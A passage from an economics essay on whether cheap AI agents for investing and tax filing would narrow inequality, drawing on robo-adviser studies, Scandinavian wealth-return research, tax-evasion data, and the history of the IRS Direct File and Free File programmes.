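They estimated that Wealthfront's portfolios had an expected return two percentage points higher than portfolios people managed themselves, and were much better diversified. In their model, the lower minimum was worth 0.8% of lifetime consumption to the new investors, or about $320 a year for someone who spends $40,000 a year. The gain was 1.7% for people over 55 and 0.6% for people under 35, because many younger investors would soon have saved $5,000 anyway.

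These results fit Mihet's model, in which inequality falls when taking part in the stock market gets cheaper, but they have limits. Part of the higher expected return is compensation for taking more kinds of risk. The investors had also chosen to join an automated service, and many already owned shares. Reher and Sokolinski think less experienced investors would gain more from the same portfolio but be less likely to sign up. They also cite evidence that people prone to bad investing habits tend to choose financial apps that reinforce those habits.

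Discussing an earlier draft, the finance researcher Jonathan Reuter also pointed out that most middle-class households couldn't get automated advice on their workplace pensions, so it could help only with their other investments, which are much smaller (Reuter 2022). An AI agent would be limited in the same way if a pension provider refused to deal with it.

### Why richer people still earn higher returns

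Richer people earned higher returns in both Norway and Sweden, where official records cover nearly everything people own. Returns would depend much less on wealth if cheap services gave everyone the same investments.

In Norway between 2005 and 2015, people at the 90th percentile of wealth earned an annual return on their net worth 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax, according to Fagereng and colleagues. Debt helps to explain the size of the gap. Suppose a household owns a $100,000 flat and owes $90,000 on it, so its net worth is $10,000. If the flat gains 3% in a year and the loan costs 5%, the household gains $3,000 and pays $4,500 in interest. It loses $1,500, a return of −15% on its net worth. An agent that cut the interest rate to 4% would save the household $900 a year and raise that return by nine points.

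Some Norwegians consistently earned higher returns than others even on insured bank deposits, where risk can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute part of the persistent difference in returns to financial knowledge, the ability to overcome inertia and, among business owners, talent. A cheap agent could plausibly close the gap on deposits, since moving money to a better account takes little skill. Someone who keeps $20,000 in an account paying two percentage points less than a rival account gives up $400 a year.

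By contrast, Bach, Calvet and Sodini's *Rich Pickings* (2020) found no sign that rich people in Sweden were better at picking investments. They earned higher returns because they took more risk. Before accounting for debt, households' expected returns exceeded the risk-free return by an estimated 2.2 percentage points a year for the poorest tenth, 4.9 for those between the top 10% and the top 5%, and 7.9 for the top 0.01%. Risky assets made up 21% of the median household's portfolio and 95% of the portfolios of the top 0.01%, according to a summary of the research in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

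The two teams disagree partly because they measured private companies differently. The Norwegian study compared a company's profits with its value for tax purposes, while the Swedish one estimated that value from the prices of comparable firms. Norwegian households also own few listed shares, so stock market risk explains less of their returns. An earlier version of the Norwegian study suggests that both explanations are partly right. Below the 95th percentile of wealth, lasting differences between individuals accounted for most of the link between wealth and returns, while risk also mattered at the top (Fagereng and colleagues). If so, better advice could help ordinary savers most but would have less effect on the gap between them and the very rich.

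A higher average return also doesn't mean the typical rich household does better. A fortune that gains 50% one year and loses 40% the next has an average return of 5% but ends up 10% smaller. As a rule of thumb, typical growth is the average return minus half the variance. For Sweden's top 0.01%, volatility from risks specific to each household's investments was 27.5% a year, which reduces typical growth by about 3.8 percentage points (0.275² / 2). For households between the 80th and 90th percentiles of wealth, it was 6%, which reduces growth by about 0.2 points. That difference cancels almost all of the richest group's lead in expected returns on net wealth, which were 8.3 points above the risk-free rate for the top 0.01% and about 4.5 to 5 points above it for the other group.

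A typical household in the top 0.01% may earn returns little better than those of a household in the ninth decile, while a few earn far more. The richest group's total wealth still tends to grow faster, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. Bach and colleagues found that differences in returns explained most of the changes in top wealth shares in Sweden between 2000 and 2007.

Much of the risk at the top came from private companies. The owners in the Swedish records take an active part in their companies, and a broker can't sell that role to an ordinary saver. Investment funds could give small savers a stake in more private companies. But Bach and colleagues found no extra return on private companies after allowing for risk, so wider access would mostly offer savers a higher return in exchange for a higher chance of losing money. A household that may need its $3,000 for a car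 repair can't take that risk, however good its agent is.

### What tax advisers can do for different clients

Two competent tax preparers would produce almost identical returns for a cashier with one job. Her employer reports her wages to the tax authority, and if she takes the standard deduction she has few choices to make. A company owner can choose when to sell shares, how to pay himself and how to pass the business on to his children. An adviser who lowers the tax rate on a $2 million gain by five percentage points saves the client $100,000. The same reduction on the cashier's $300 of bank interest would save her $15.

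Yet many businesses miss tax refunds that require no elaborate planning. Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, studied more than 1.2 million American corporate tax returns from 1998 to 2011, each from a company that had made a loss and could use it to get back tax paid on earlier profits. The company could instead save the loss to reduce future tax. At a 35% tax rate, a $100 loss was worth $35 as an immediate refund, but only $30.60, at a 7% discount rate, if the company saved it and had to wait two years for its next profit.

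Only 37% of eligible companies claimed the refund. Companies claimed only $68 billion of the $124 billion they could have claimed in 2008 and 2009, when many of them badly needed cash, according to Chicago Booth.

Zwick measured the effect of advice by following companies that changed tax preparers, including some whose old preparer had died or moved away. Certified public accountants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim the refund than preparers without a professional licence. Better preparers made a difference for small firms but not for the largest ones, which already had expert help.

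The clients with the worst advice gained the most from better advice, as optimists would expect to happen with cheap agents. However, the median company in the study had sales of $1.5 million, so many of the owners who gained were probably well off. An accountant also raised the claim rate by much less than the 63 percentage points needed for every company to claim. An agent that checked every return for an unclaimed refund might do much better, although some large companies had good reasons not to claim, such as the way the refund interacted with other taxes. Congress abolished this refund in its 2017 tax reform, so an adviser would also need to keep up with changes in the rules.

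### A service for sale only to the very rich

Some tax services would be unavailable to most people even if they cost almost nothing. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019), in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, studied illegal evasion in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. They matched tax records to customer lists leaked from HSBC's Swiss private bank and Mossack Fonseca, the law firm in the Panama Papers, and to people who confessed under tax amnesties. The richest 0.01% of households owned about half of the wealth hidden offshore and evaded about 25% of the tax they owed. Random audits, which can't detect most offshore accounts, found evasion of less than 5% in every part of the wealth distribution.

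Households with $50 million hid money much more often than households with $2 million. Alstadsæter and colleagues think this is because the banks chose their customers. Private banks often required at least $10 million or $20 million in assets. Automatic reporting by employers and banks makes evasion hard for wage earners, but it doesn't explain the difference between these two groups of households. The cost of hiding money doesn't explain it either, because a shell company costs only a few hundred dollars.

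Suppose a bank charges a 1% annual fee on $5 billion of hidden money. It makes $50 million whether it has 100 clients with $50 million each or 5,000 clients with $1 million each. If each client has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a leak that exposes the bank, the annual chance of exposure is about 1% with 100 clients and 39% with 5,000, so the bank has good reason to turn away the smaller clients.

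Cheaper paperwork through AI wouldn't change this calculation. Making tax evasion available to everyone wouldn't reduce inequality much either, since people with ordinary jobs have little to hide. Better enforcement would narrow the gap more directly. People who used Norway's amnesty paid about 30% more tax afterwards and didn't seem to offset this through legal tax avoidance. The estimates of evasion mostly describe the period around 2007. Many tax havens have since started sharing bank records with other governments, so evasion may be lower now.

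Hidden wealth also makes inequality look smaller than it is. In Norway, counting it raises the wealth share of the top 0.01% by around 25%, according to the University of Copenhagen (2018).

### Free tax help for people on low incomes

The American government supports several ways to file a tax return for free. Trained volunteers prepare returns through Volunteer Income Tax Assistance (VITA) and Tax Counseling for the Elderly (TCE). Free File lets people below an income limit use commercial software. Direct File, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran itself in 2024 and 2025, guided people through a simple return online. The table uses figures for the 2024 tax year from the Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025).

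| Programme | Eligible | Returns filed | Take-up | Average income of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA | 67 million | 1.6 million | 2.4% | $32,000 |
| TCE | 22 million | 1.2 million | 5.5% | $42,000 |
| Free File | 98 million | 2.7 million | 2.8% | $29,000 |
| Direct File | 32 million | 0.3 million | 0.9% | $50,000 |

The average income on all returns was $90,000, so these programmes reach people who earn less. But few eligible people use them. Some people file for free in other ways, such as with software companies' own free products. The industry estimates more than 25 million such returns a year, but the IRS can't check that figure.

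The volunteer programmes seem to be good value. The IRS gave them $53 million in grants in 2025, or about $19 per return, not counting the volunteers' time, the software and the money that VITA's partners must contribute. They are hard to expand because they can't use the grants to hire professional preparers.

For many low earners, the fee for preparing a return matters less than the credits they claim on it. The earned income tax credit, which tops up low wages, was worth up to $7,830 to a family with three or more children in the 2024 tax year. The IRS has long estimated that about one in five eligible people don't claim it. A worker on $30,000 who misses a $3,000 credit forgoes the equivalent of a tenth of her income. An agent that identified the credit would narrow the relative gap by far more than one that only made filing free, but it would first have to reach people who don't file.

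### What Direct File achieved

Direct File opened as a pilot in 12 states in 2024 and expanded to 25 states in 2025. The IRS accepted 140,803 Direct File returns in the first year and 296,531 in the second. In a first-year survey, 69% of respondents rated the service excellent and another 22% rated it above average. However, the survey went only to people who had submitted a return, and more than half of those who started one never submitted it.

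The same thing happened in 2025, when 751,000 people registered and 59% of them did not file through the system, according to *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog. Some found out that they weren't eligible, for example because they had self-employment income, and others had technical problems. The IRS never surveyed the people who gave up. The system did get more reliable, and the share of submissions that the IRS rejected fell from 27% to 12%.

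In October 2025 the Treasury Department announced that it would suspend Direct File because few people had used it and it had cost at least $41 million, or $138 per accepted return. Critics also objected to the IRS's role. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *A Better Way Forward on Tax Filing* refers to conflicts of interest, presumably because the agency that collects the tax would also help people work out how much they owe.

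Supporters reply that the government never gave Direct File a fair chance. Zucker and Given (2026), in *Direct File usage and cost levels*, point out that the pilot opened fully only in March 2024, when about half of those who would file by the deadline already had. In 2025 the new administration largely abandoned plans to promote the service. Elon Musk posted in February that he had "deleted" the team behind it, and several news reports wrongly said it had closed. Merici Vinton, a former deputy head of the programme, said it was "killed before hitting scale", according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025).

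Given used to lead the product at the IRS, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the argument about scale is sound. He and Zucker estimate that Direct File would cost $40 million a year to run plus $8 in customer service for each return. With N returns, the cost of each one is therefore

$8 + $40 million / N

At 300,000 returns, this comes to about $141 per return, close to the actual figure of $138. The projection for 2028 is 9.3 million returns at $12 each. It assumes that nearly every state takes part, that about 78 million taxpayers are eligible, and that 12% of them use Direct File. That 12% seems optimistic, since only 2.8% of eligible taxpayers use Free File after more than 20 years. At Free File's rate, there would be about 2.2 million returns at $26 each, which is still much less than $138.

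Direct File probably did little to reduce inequality in its two years. Its users were mostly young, single wage earners, and only 10.6% claimed the earned income tax credit, compared with 14.9% of all filers. Zucker and Given compare its cost with the roughly $160 the average taxpayer spends on filing, and conclude that it already benefited society. But that average includes people who pay accountants for complicated returns. Many Direct File users could probably have filed for free elsewhere, so they saved less than $160.

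### How tax companies limited free filing

Intuit owns TurboTax, the best-known American tax software. Intuit and its rival H&R Block dominate the market for software that people use to prepare their own returns, and both opposed Direct File.

Tax software companies had dealt with the threat of a public filing service once before. Free File began in 2003 as a partnership between the IRS and software companies, and for years their agreement prevented the IRS from creating its own free system (Fortune, 2023). According to Bloomberg Government's *Filing Taxes Free at IRS Will Change Again, Explained*, some companies at first offered free filing to everybody, and 5 million people used Free File in 2005. The IRS then agreed to limit eligibility by income because it feared that free filing would put companies out of business. Twenty years later, the programme handles about half as many returns.

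Intuit and H&R Block both left Free File after ProPublica reported that they had hidden their Free File pages from search engines and steered people towards paid products. Intuit later paid $141 million to settle allegations that it had unfairly charged low-income customers for software that should have been free, according to Public Citizen's *House Republicans do the Bidding of Big Tax Prep*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also took action against Intuit for advertising a free version of TurboTax that most taxpayers couldn't use. In March 2026 an appeals court cancelled the FTC's order, ruling that the constitution didn't allow the commission to judge such a case itself (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) explains that the FTC would have to start again in an ordinary court.

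Intuit spent $25.6 million on lobbying between 2006 and early 2023, and H&R Block spent about $9.6 million (Fortune, 2023). Intuit spent about $3 million in the first nine months of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Tax Prep, GOP-Aligned Groups Lobby to End IRS' Direct File*, 2025). These totals cover every issue the companies lobbied on, not only free filing. Supporters of Direct File also lobbied but spent far less (Bloomberg Government, *Direct File Lobbying Kept Up Despite Looming End*, 2025).

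Tax software companies would have lost $465 million a year if Direct File had reached 9.3 million returns and each user would otherwise have paid $50 for software. No individual taxpayer would lobby Congress to save $50. Galanter described this advantage of repeat players, who can afford to spend money on shaping the rules.

Direct File probably closed for reasons beyond lobbying. Brookings' *The battle over Direct File* (2025) attributes Republican opposition both to the industry's campaign and to a belief that government shouldn't expand its services. An industry lobbyist told NOTUS that the programme was "unnecessary, costly and unauthorized". The programme also had few users to defend it.

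### AI in investing and tax preparation

Direct File's last season offers a small piece of evidence about AI for ordinary taxpayers. Its chatbot answered questions about eligibility, and by April 2025 it had resolved 68% of more than 16,000 conversations without a human, according to FedScoop's *IRS overestimated Direct File costs last year by $45 million*. This helped, but the programme's main weakness was that it had so few users to share its fixed costs, which made up most of the cost of each return. If AI had halved the $8 per return that Zucker and Given allow for customer service, the cost of a return in 2025 would have fallen only from about $141 to $137.

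AI is reaching rich people partly through the advisers they already have. Bick and colleagues found that most personal financial advisers already use AI at work, and Kirkland & Ellis built its first AI tool for private equity firms. Neither example shows that rich clients are earning higher returns because of AI. If the Swedish results apply elsewhere, even excellent AI might add little to rich investors' returns, because the rich in Sweden earned more mostly by taking more risk, not by knowing more.

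AI may matter more for small savers who now get no advice. A good agent could tell them to pay off a credit card, move their savings and buy a cheap index fund. That advice is simple enough for a free agent to give, so paying for a better one would add little. The danger is that the developer of a free agent might earn more when its users trade.

### When a cheap service narrows the gap

With index funds, the best product is simple and cheap. Once everyone can buy it, spending more improves the result very little. Choosing a savings account, claiming a wage credit and filing a cashier's tax return are similar. A cheap agent should narrow the relative gap in these tasks between people with and without expert help, because those with it already get most of the benefit.

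Cheap advice does much less to reduce inequality when people need wealth to use it. Free advice from an agent on selling a family company, however thorough, doesn't help someone who doesn't own one. If agents make this kind of planning cheaper, most of the savings will go to people with businesses and large investments.

Even a simple product can fail to spread if existing companies can block it. Traditional brokers couldn't close Vanguard or Schwab once regulators had ended fixed commissions. To end Direct File, tax software companies only had to persuade a government that was already hostile to it. A public AI agent could be ended the same way, while an open-weight model would be harder to withdraw.

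The IRS offers free electronic versions of its paper tax forms to people of any income. The forms do basic arithmetic but give no guidance, and only about 400,000 people used them for the 2024 tax year. Their average income was $103,000, above the average for all taxpayers, so a free service that requires skill seems to attract the people who need help least. A cheap agent could provide the missing guidance and fill in a cashier's forms in a few minutes. But the IRS runs the service in partnership with Free File, Inc., an organization of tax software companies that would have a strong incentive to keep agents out.
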